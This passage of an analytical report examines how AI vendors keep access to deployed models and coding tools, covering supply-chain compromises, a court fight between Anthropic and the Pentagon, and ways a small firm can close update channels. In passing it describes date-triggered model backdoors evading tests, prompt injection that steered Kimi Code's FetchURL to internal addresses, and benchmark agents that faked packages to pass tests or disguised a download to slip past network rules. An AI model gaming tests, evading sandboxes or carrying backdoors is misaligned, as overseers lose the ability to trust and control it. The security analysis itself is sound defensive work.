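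Pinning a package to one version blocks new versions, whether the vendor or an intruder made them. lilMONSTER estimates that 40–50% of users were vulnerable in the LiteLLM attack because they had not pinned the package. But pinning only protects users if the tool verifies the code it receives. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes a flaw in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI that researchers disclosed in September 2026. The tools requested the pinned version of a plugin but never checked that the code they received matched it.

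Building from source would have avoided the bad Cline and LiteLLM packages, because the intruders had not changed either project's main source code. In Amazon's case, the malicious code was in the public repository, so anyone building from source would have compiled it too.

Whether network limits stop malware depends on where it sends its data. A firm that allowed connections only to approved addresses would have blocked the server behind the tampered Claude Code extension. But the Nx malware used GitHub, which many engineers need for their work, and postmark-mcp sent its hidden copies as ordinary email.

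### Evidence that would shift the balance

The most telling evidence would be a malicious release with a valid signature that went to one customer and matched no public version. Either the vendor or an intruder with the signing keys could have produced it, so investigators would need the build records to see who had approved it. They should also look at how the vendor responded, since an honest company would normally warn the customer and keep a copy of the file. A clean-up like GoldenSpy's would be suspicious, though a frightened but innocent company might do the same.

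A written order, or credible testimony from an employee who carried one out, would be better evidence of compulsion than anything in the code. Such evidence can take a long time to appear. Reporters finally told the full Crypto AG story with the help of the CIA's classified history of the operation.

There would be more reason to worry mainly about intruders if outsiders could reliably detect targeted changes. For example, if vendors kept public release logs, several years without an unexplained entry would be good evidence that they were not sending special versions to chosen customers.

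If better security at the vendors made stolen publishing credentials rare, intruders would no longer be much likelier than the vendor to misuse updates, and the vendor would account for a larger share of the remaining risk.

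## What it takes to end a vendor's access: Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the US military claimed that Anthropic could interfere with Claude while soldiers were relying on it. Anthropic denied this, and the dispute went to court. The case is useful for judging when a vendor's access has ended, because both Anthropic and a hostile customer had to show what Anthropic could still do to a model after handing it over.

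American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon, whose official name is now the Department of War, adopted Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, in March 2025. It received the models through Anthropic's partner companies. The department later demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 3 March 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary, designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. Anthropic challenged one designation in a federal court in California and the other in the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court that had upheld the ban on Kaspersky.

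The department's reasons came from a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, an under secretary who was also negotiating the contract with Anthropic. Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable its technology, or change the model's behaviour during an operation, if it thought the military had crossed the company's limits. He also warned of hidden biases or backdoors. Much of this resembles the case against Kaspersky, except that no foreign government was involved and the department feared sabotage by the vendor itself.

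Anthropic answered that once the Pentagon deploys a model, the company cannot see how it is used, has no technical control over it and has no "kill switch", according to Axios' *Anthropic: No "kill switch" for AI in classified settings*. Anthropic added that the Pentagon could test models before deploying them.

### What Anthropic could do after delivery

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). She treated these facts about the military's copies of Claude as undisputed:

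- Anthropic only provides the model to the department or to one of its main contractors. It cannot access, alter or shut down a copy in use.
- A copy in use does not change. Anthropic cannot update it like ordinary software, and has to train a new model that completely replaces the old one.
- The department and outside cloud companies test each new model, and the department must approve it before use. Anthropic responds to feedback but does not run or supervise the tests.
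- Anthropic cannot see the department's prompts.

The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that check for harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene, while Claude Gov has only a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score. The monitor cannot affect the model's behaviour, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. Anthropic banned certain military uses by contract but had no technical means of enforcing the bans.

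A vendor can therefore have very different access to two customers, depending on how each runs the vendor's model. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic then had to work with the government and its partners to fix the problem.

The findings rest on sworn statements by two Anthropic executives, who had an obvious interest in denying that the company had access. The department ran the systems, had started an audit of its Anthropic software for intrusions, and had a strong incentive to contradict the executives, but it produced no evidence that they were wrong. This is fairly strong evidence for their account, though not as good as an independent inspection.

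The government also changed its argument. On 17 March Michael declared that Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he dropped this claim and discussed only updates. The government's lawyers eventually wrote that whether Anthropic had real-time access "is not DoW's true concern". They also conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

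### Why Anthropic won in California

The lack of access helped Anthropic, but the ruling did not depend on it alone. Lin ruled that officials had retaliated against the company for criticising them in public, which the First Amendment forbids, and had denied it due process by giving it no chance to respond beforehand. The facts about access mattered most to the due process ruling, because Anthropic could easily have corrected Michael's mistake if anyone had asked.

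The designation also went beyond the procurement law behind it, which concerns the risk of an "adversary" sabotaging or subverting a system. Lin read this as covering secret acts, not an open argument about contract terms. The department had not explained why milder measures would not work. She concluded that its stated reasons appeared to be a pretext, partly because Michael had emailed Anthropic the day after the designation saying the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

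Lin wrote that she did not need the detailed evidence about Anthropic's technology to reach her conclusion under the procurement law. Her ruling therefore leaves open whether a vendor without access can be a supply-chain risk. The government was expected to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*.

### The next model

The government's remaining argument was that Anthropic might secretly poison a future model before delivering it. Lin answered that the department tests every model and decides when to deploy it. She added that many defence suppliers could try to hide unwanted functions in an update. Anthropic differed only in that the department said it no longer trusted the company, and Lin found no articulable reason to expect sabotage.

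The worry about poisoned models is more reasonable than the government's evidence for it suggests. The testers give Claude prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with those of other models and people. A model with a date-triggered backdoor, like those in *Sleeper Agents*, might pass every test run before the trigger date unless the testers put later dates in their prompts.

The government had offered no evidence that its tests would miss a planted weakness, and Lin relied on that. This is a proper way to decide a lawsuit, but it does not show whether the tests would miss one.

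Still, the same worry applies to whichever company replaces Anthropic. It is a good reason to test every model harder and to use more than one supplier. To justify excluding Anthropic in particular, the department needed a reason to think Anthropic was more likely than its rivals to plant something. The department cited Anthropic's public statements and its refusal to accept the contract terms. But a company planning sabotage would have done better to accept the terms and say nothing.

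### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The second case has so far gone against Anthropic. On 8 April, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), three D.C. Circuit judges refused to suspend the other designation while they considered it, but did not decide who was right. They thought that forcing the military to keep an unwanted supplier during a conflict would do more harm than Anthropic's likely financial losses, and noted that the department relied on Anthropic for regular updates.

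The judges also told both sides to explain whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery. Jones Walker, a law firm, pointed out that Lin had addressed access after delivery in an earlier ruling. It argued that if the appeals court read the record the same way, the technical case for the second designation would fail too.

At the hearing on 19 May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that Anthropic's model might not work as the government wanted, and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Neither concern depends on Anthropic having a connection to the model.

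On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation over the dissent of Judge Karen Henderson. Katsas's opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) relied on a broader law than the one in the California case. It covers the risk that "any person", not just an adversary, may "manipulate" a product to deny its use. Anthropic admitted that it trains restrictions into Claude, and Katsas wrote that these had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, with no bad motive required, according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court.

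The majority also answered Anthropic's point about the kill switch by saying that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

This is a reasonable point about the department's dependence on Anthropic for future models, which is a separate matter from Anthropic's access to the current one. The department can reject a new model, but it cannot make Anthropic supply a better one. Commerce had a similar worry that Kaspersky might withhold updates from selected customers. AI models improve so quickly that a military that refused every new one would soon fall behind. A customer can reduce this dependence by buying from several companies.

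The majority's definition is too broad to help a buyer decide whether a vendor's access has ended. Every developer trains its models to do some things and refuse others, so a customer could not remove this kind of risk after delivery. Even the engineering firm's isolated copy of Kimi K3 would seem to meet the definition, because Moonshot decided how to train it.

Henderson argued that the law was meant for deliberate, deceptive acts. She objected that the majority's reading would cover a contractor that openly enforced restrictions the department disliked. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. The two courts do not seem to disagree about what Anthropic can do to a model already in use.

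On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still listed as ongoing in mid-November (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to the request, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

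### The conditions that ended access

The California findings describe five conditions that closed Anthropic's access to the military's copies of Claude. A coding tool on an ordinary laptop meets few of them by default.

| Condition | Claude in the Pentagon's systems | Coding tool on an ordinary laptop |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor cannot reach the copy in use | Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut it down | The tool contacts its vendor. Anthropic can change Claude Code's settings remotely and stop old versions from running |
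| The copy stays the same until the customer replaces it | It does not change, and a new model must replace it completely | Claude Code, Qwen Code and Kimi Code install new versions by themselves |
| Someone other than the vendor tests and approves each replacement | The department and cloud companies test it, and the department approves it | Usually nobody does. Codex asks the user, who may know only the version number |
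| The vendor receives no data from use | Anthropic cannot see prompts or risk scores | The vendor often receives telemetry, and also receives prompts and code if it hosts the model |
| The vendor cannot intervene during use | Claude Gov's monitor only records scores | A vendor that hosts the model can block or change its answers |

The conditions depend on one another. Testing a model would achieve little if Anthropic could alter it the next day. A fixed copy that sent every prompt back to Anthropic would still let the company spy on the military, though not sabotage an operation.

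The engineering firm's isolated copy of Kimi K3 meets all of these conditions except perhaps the one about testing. A small firm cannot test a model as thoroughly as the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers can, so it may approve a new one largely on trust.

Kimi Code on the same firm's laptops does not meet most of the conditions by default. The firm hosts the model, so Moonshot would have little chance to use its servers to block or change the model's answers. But a new version of Kimi Code could change those answers on the laptop before the engineer saw them.

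Approving each replacement is also much more work for a coding tool than for a model, because developers release major models every few months, whereas a new version of Claude Code can appear almost every day. But reviewers can learn more from each new version of a tool, because they can compare its code with the previous version and see what changed. Nobody can read the weights of a new model and be sure that it contains no backdoor.

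The conditions have to cover every program involved. Lin's findings were about the model. They could all remain true if the department connected its fixed, tested copy of Claude to a harness that updated itself over the internet, but the harness's vendor could still run new code on the department's machines.

The government's lawyers told the California court that the designation would not stop a military contractor from using Claude under a general licence to write software for a national security system, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a summary on the law firm Wiley's website. A contractor could do that work with Claude Code on an ordinary laptop, where Anthropic has far more access than it had to the Pentagon's copies of Claude. The lawyers said the department could still forbid such use, but would have to do so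 separately from the designation.

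## What it costs to close the update channel

The engineering firm could copy most of the conditions that kept Anthropic out of the Pentagon's copies of Claude, but it has perhaps 20 laptops and nobody whose main job is testing software. Being free not to install the vendor's tool only helps such a firm if it has a practical alternative.

It has six main options, which it can combine. The table shows what each does to the three parts of ongoing access.

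| Option | Can the vendor still change the code? | What can the software reach? | Can data still reach the vendor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn off updates and telemetry | No, if the program obeys its settings | As much as before | Less |
| Pin one version | Not through new versions, but perhaps through remote settings or plugins | As much as before | Yes |
| Use a third party's package | Only when the packager adopts a release | As much as before | Yes |
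| Use a fork | Only through changes that the fork adopts | Somewhat less, if the fork tightens permissions | Depends on the fork |
| Use another maker's harness | No, but the new maker can | As much as before | No, unless the vendor hosts the model |
| Run the tool in a container with a restricted network | Not by itself | One project and a few addresses | No, unless the vendor hosts the model |

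Only the container reliably limits what the vendor's code can reach. The other options mostly let the firm choose who may change the program, which can still read the firm's source code.

### Turning off updates and telemetry

This is free and takes a few minutes, but it works only if the vendor's program applies its own settings correctly, which Kimi Code has not always done. Moonshot AI's documentation says users can turn off the tool's telemetry by setting a variable called KIMI_DISABLE_TELEMETRY. Until version 0.41.0, released on 4 September 2026, that variable had no effect in print mode, which scripts use to run the tool without a conversation, according to Moonshot's changelog. Moonshot listed this as a bug, and nothing suggests that it was deliberate. A firm that used print mode might still have been sending data after it thought it had turned telemetry off.

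An administrator also has to repeat the check when the tool changes. The single-program version of Kimi Code for Windows gained automatic updates on 18 August, so a firm that had found no updater in an earlier version could no longer rely on that finding. Kimi Code's predecessor, kimi-cli, had its own variable for turning off update checks, KIMI_CLI_NO_AUTO_UPDATE. A firm moving to the newer tool should test whether its old setting still works.

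### Pinning and a missed fix

Pinning stops Moonshot from replacing the program, but it also blocks fixes. In July 2026, for example, Moonshot fixed a flaw (CVE-2026-17534) in FetchURL, the tool that downloads web pages for the model. A copy pinned to a version from before the fix still has that flaw.

FetchURL should refuse addresses inside the user's own network, such as an internal wiki or another program on the same laptop. JFrog's *Kimi Code is vulnerable to a FetchURL SSRF Protection Bypass* (2026) explains that Kimi Code only compared the text of an address with a list of forbidden ones. There were two ways around this:

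- An attacker could use a public name that leads to an internal address. Kimi Code refused to fetch a page from "localhost", the usual name for the user's own machine, but fetched it from localtest.me, which leads to the same place.
- A public page could redirect to an internal one. Kimi Code followed the redirect without checking the new address.

An attacker only had to get such an address to the model, for example through instructions hidden in a web page. Kimi Code runs FetchURL without the user's approval, even in manual mode. JFrog, the security company that found the flaw, rated its severity medium, at 5.5 out of 10. To read the internal page, the attacker would still have needed a way to get its contents out.

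Moonshot's fix in version 0.27.0 looks up the address a hostname points to, rejects internal addresses and repeats the check at every redirect. Engineers with automatic updates could get it from 17 July, ten days before JFrog published instructions for reproducing the attack. A firm that had pinned version 0.26.0, released one day before the fix, would still have been vulnerable after the instructions were public.

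That firm could have avoided most of the risk by reading the release notes. They described the repair clearly, although it was one of ten bug fixes and had no CVE number or warning. Watching only for CVE notices would be less safe. The notes for version 0.25.0, released the day before 0.27.0, also give no CVE number for a more alarming flaw, which let people use every function of Kimi Code's web server without the access token.

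Pinning seems to do little harm to the quality of the tool's work. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 successive stable releases of Qwen Code with one fixed model, running each of 50 bug-fixing tasks twice. It found no statistically significant improvement, while later releases used nearly twice as many tokens. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5 in a year-old release of Claude Code, where its score on 45 hard tasks was within one task of its scores in the current version.

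Both tests are small and measure only bug fixing, and an old version may also lack support for a new model. Even so, the tests suggest that a firm should worry more about missed security fixes than about worse code.

### How much there is to review

A cautious firm might want to read every change before accepting it. Socket, a company that scans software packages, lists 466 published versions of Qwen Code on its page *@qwen-code/qwen-code*, the latest dated 23 May 2026. The first came out on 1 August 2025, so Alibaba published about 11 versions a week.

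Most of these were test builds, which the firm could ignore. Ben Sghaier and colleagues counted 43 stable releases among the first 288, or about 1.5 a week. If that proportion held, about 70 of the 466 versions were stable.

Counting releases understates the work of reviewing updates, because one release can contain many changes. Qwen Code's developers made about 20 changes a day during the study. Reading each for five minutes, which is probably too little for a security review, would take nearly 12 hours a week.

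Kimi Code had 41 releases between 6 August and 26 November, or about 2.6 a week. Its release notes are not enough for a full review, because in many of them Moonshot writes only that it fixed "several known issues" and refers readers to GitHub. But a firm would want to know about some of the changes they list. On 2 September Moonshot made the tool's automatic mode block dangerous commands, such as those that delete whole folders, and two days later it removed the block.

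A firm of this size will probably not read all the code. It could focus on the code for permissions, updates and network connections, and have a model review the rest. Andrew Ng's team used open-weight models for a security review in *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*. The firm would do better to use a model from a vendor other than the one whose code it is checking.

### The FreeBSD package

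A firm can let a packager choose releases instead of reviewing them itself. The operating system FreeBSD has packaged Qwen Code since April 2026, and the package-tracking site FreshPorts records every update.

The maintainer, Olivier Cochard, moved the package to version 0.15.3 on 27 April and did not update it again until 6 July, when he adopted 0.19.6. In those ten weeks Alibaba published versions including 0.16.1 and 0.18.0. People who relied on the package got none of the fixes, but they also avoided the new updater in 0.18.0, which did not require releases to be signed.

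The package has since kept up better, with no gap longer than 29 days. But FreeBSD also has a quarterly branch for people who want fewer changes. When the main package reached version 0.26.9 on 7 November, the quarterly branch still had 0.23.0, which had entered the main package two months earlier.

FreeBSD records a hash for each version, so Alibaba cannot quietly give one of the package's users a different file. However, the package appears to use Alibaba's prebuilt release from npm instead of building from source. If so, Cochard controls when users get Alibaba's code but not what is in it. The firm would also have to turn off Qwen Code's own updater, which might otherwise install a second copy in the user's home folder.

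### DefectDojo's fork

DefectDojo, which makes software for tracking security flaws, changed Kimi Code itself. It wanted to run an AI agent on every flaw it found, which was expensive with Claude. Kimi K3 cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, while Claude Fable 5 cost $10 and $50. Because the prompts would contain security findings and customer-related data, the company ran Kimi K3 through an American hosting service whose privacy terms it accepted.

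The harness would still have the company's files and passwords, often with nobody watching. DefectDojo therefore audited it, and Anderson says it found behaviour that the company would have reported in a customer's systems. It made ten changes to version 0.34.0:

1. Automatic mode no longer approves shell commands or web requests by default.
2. The tool enforces the user's permission rules, and refuses a request if it cannot decide.
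3. When the tool runs unattended and needs approval, it stops instead of waiting forever.
4. A rule that allows a command covers only that command, so the model can't add a second one to the end.
5. The file tools check where symbolic links lead, so a link inside the project cannot open a file outside it.
6. Protection for sensitive files also covers searches, which previously could have revealed their contents.
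7. The tool asks before writing to files that another program will later run, such as the startup file of the command line.
8. Web requests face stricter limits on internal addresses, and the tool checks downloaded files for tampering or damage.
9. The plugin catalogue stays at a fixed version, and the program does not update itself unattended.
10. Telemetry is off unless the user turns it on, and users can also stop the tool from fetching tips from Moonshot.

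Only the last two deal mainly with Moonshot's access. The first seven limit the model, or an outsider who tricks it.

DefectDojo still pays for Claude Fable 5 to plan the work, investigate problems and check the results for mistakes. The hardened Kimi Code runs a cheaper, weaker model for the well-defined tasks in between, which use most of the tokens.

The fork fixed some problems before Moonshot did. Moonshot blocked a similar escape through symbolic links on 23 September, five weeks after Anderson announced the fork. It fixed a fault in applying permission rules on 12 November, twelve weeks after the announcement.

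But a fork can fall behind quickly. By the day of the announcement, Moonshot had released at least three newer versions. One of them fixed two flaws that let an attacker plant a program on a Windows machine for Kimi Code to run by mistake. A fork that stayed at 0.34.0 would miss that fix and every other change in the later releases. To keep up, DefectDojo has to adapt its ten changes to a program that Moonshot updates several times a week.

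Anyone who installs the fork also has to trust DefectDojo and the security of its accounts. The same is true of smaller projects. AI-Radar reports that there is a fork of Qwen Code without telemetry, which may suit a firm that wants only that change.

### Kimi K3 in other companies' harnesses

Using another maker's harness removes Moonshot's software from the laptops. The firm then needs to know whether Kimi K3 works as well in that harness. It may not, because developers reportedly train some models to work with particular harnesses.

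The most useful evidence comes from *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a corrected set of 642 programming tasks. Kimi K3 solved 97.7% of them in OpenCode, a popular open-source harness, 97.5% in mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model little more than a command line, and 96.0% in Pi. None of these harnesses comes from Moonshot. Even if Kimi K3 solved every task in Moonshot's own harness, Kimi Code, using OpenCode instead would lower its score by only 2.3 percentage points.

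These tasks are easy for the best models, so any differences are hard to see. On the 51 hardest, Kimi K3 solved 45 in OpenCode, 45 in mini-SWE-agent and 41 in Pi. Inkling, another open-weight model, was more sensitive to the choice of agent software, and its scores on the full set varied by 7.5 points.

Many comparisons run each model once, so luck can look like an effect of the harness. To account for this, Liu and Han repeated runs when they tested seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent. On their 45 hard tasks, switching harnesses changed the result on 13% of tasks, the same share as rerunning the same harness. On a larger set, they could rule out a difference of more than five points in eight of twelve comparisons.

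There were exceptions in both directions. With the model Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode's solve rate was 8 to 9 points lower than the others', probably because it did not let the model continue after an answer reached the length limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks, OpenCode's solve rate was 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent's.

The vendors' own tools had no clear advantage. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 21 of the 45 hard tasks in DeepSeek's harness and between 19 and 23 in the other three. Claude Opus 5.5 scored about two points higher in Claude Code on the larger set, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons and did not appear on the hard tasks.

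In *DCAS*, Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026) found much larger losses in smaller models that developers had trained further on recorded coding sessions. One model fell from 49.7% in OpenHands, the harness used for its training, to 20.4% in mini-SWE-agent. Another fell from 52.6% to 8.4% in OpenCode, which could not read most of the model's tool calls. One model without this extra training also varied widely, from 29% to 8%, so training on one harness probably doesn't fully explain the losses.

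Kimi K3's results suggest that a similar collapse is unlikely in the three harnesses tested. A firm with a small specialised model should be more careful.

Changing harness can have a larger effect on running costs. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent. Liu and Han found that one model cost three to four times as much in the most expensive harness as in the cheapest. Vats and Golev (2026) report a fortyfold difference in tokens in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, though they suspect that part of it arises because the harnesses count tokens differently. The engineering firm runs its own model, so extra tokens would use more of its server time rather than increase its bill.

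### Features and subscriptions

Engineers who close the update channel would lose some features that benchmarks don't measure, such as Kimi Code's official plugins for controlling a computer or browser and its remote access to a session. They could replace some of these with other tool servers, but each replacement might bring its own update channel.

Vendors can also offer lower prices only through their own tools. In January 2026 Anthropic began blocking other companies' harnesses from using Claude subscriptions, which can cost heavy users much less than paying for each token. An engineer who left Claude Code but kept using Claude could therefore pay more.

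Users who keep the vendor's tool can also lose cheap access. Alibaba cut the free allowance for Qwen Code from 1,000 requests a day to 100 on 13 April 2026, and ended it two days later. The engineering firm avoids both problems because it has its own copy of the weights.

### Working without the internet

A container with a restricted network is somewhat less convenient for engineers, but a coding agent can still do a lot of work in one. In Liu and Han's tests and those for *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, the tools could connect only to the model.

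Benchmark tasks usually come with the software packages they need, but a real project often has to download new ones. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* reports that when agents could not download a package, some made a fake one. Their work passed the tests in their own sandboxes but failed in a clean container. In another run, Gemini disguised a download request as traffic to the model, but the network rules still blocked it.

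The firm would therefore need an internal store of approved packages, and should test finished code in a fresh container. It would also have to install any helper programs in advance. Liu and Han had to do this for OpenCode, whose search tools download a program the first time they run.

### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require many vendors to turn on automatic security updates by default, but also to let users refuse them. The Act has been in force since 10 December 2024, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *The Cyber Resilience Act*. Vendors have had to report actively exploited flaws since 11 September 2026, and most other requirements apply from 11 December 2027.

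The text in Danish Standards' *Essential cybersecurity requirements and definitions* requires automatic security updates by default "where applicable". Vendors must also provide "a clear and easy-to-use opt-out mechanism", tell users about available updates and let them postpone installation. The guide *User Control* notes that the instructions must explain how to turn automatic updates off.

The Act will also require vendors to separate security updates from new features where feasible, according to the encyclopedia entry *Cyber Resilience Act*. Separate security updates could help the firm more than the opt-out, which Kimi Code already has. Version 0.27.0 combined the FetchURL repair with a new copying command and nine other bug fixes. If Moonshot had released the repair alone, a firm could have reviewed and installed it much faster.

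The Act exempts open-source software that nobody supplies commercially, though Moonshot may not qualify because Kimi Code helps sell the company's paid services. The Act's opt-out applies to security updates, so it might not let users refuse changes made through remote settings.

### What the firm could do

The engineering firm's best choice is probably to run a fixed version of a harness in a container that can reach only the firm's model server and its store of approved packages. With those limits, the firm could even keep Kimi Code. The FetchURL flaw would have done little harm, since the tool could have reached only those two servers and the container itself.

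Somebody would have to read the release notes each week, rebuild the container about once a month, and install urgent fixes sooner. This seems manageable for a firm that already runs its own model.

None of the studies ran Kimi K3 in Kimi Code, so the firm should compare its preferred harness with Moonshot's on its own past tasks. A few dozen tasks would reveal only a large drop in performance. By Liu and Han's calculation, a test with 45 tasks would detect a 13-point difference only about half the time, and reliably detecting a five-point difference would take about 445 tasks.

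Whether most firms could do this depends more on staff time and habits than on benchmark scores. Researchers could follow about 20 small firms for six months, half keeping the default setup and half using the container. They would record the hours each firm spent on updates, how long security fixes took to arrive, and how many engineers installed a second copy outside the container.

Closing the update channel would look practical if firms spent only a few hours a week on it, installed urgent fixes within days and had few engineers bypassing the container. If fixes were delayed as long as FreeBSD's ten weeks, or if there were many unapproved copies, closing the channel would seem to suit mainly organisations with their own security staff.
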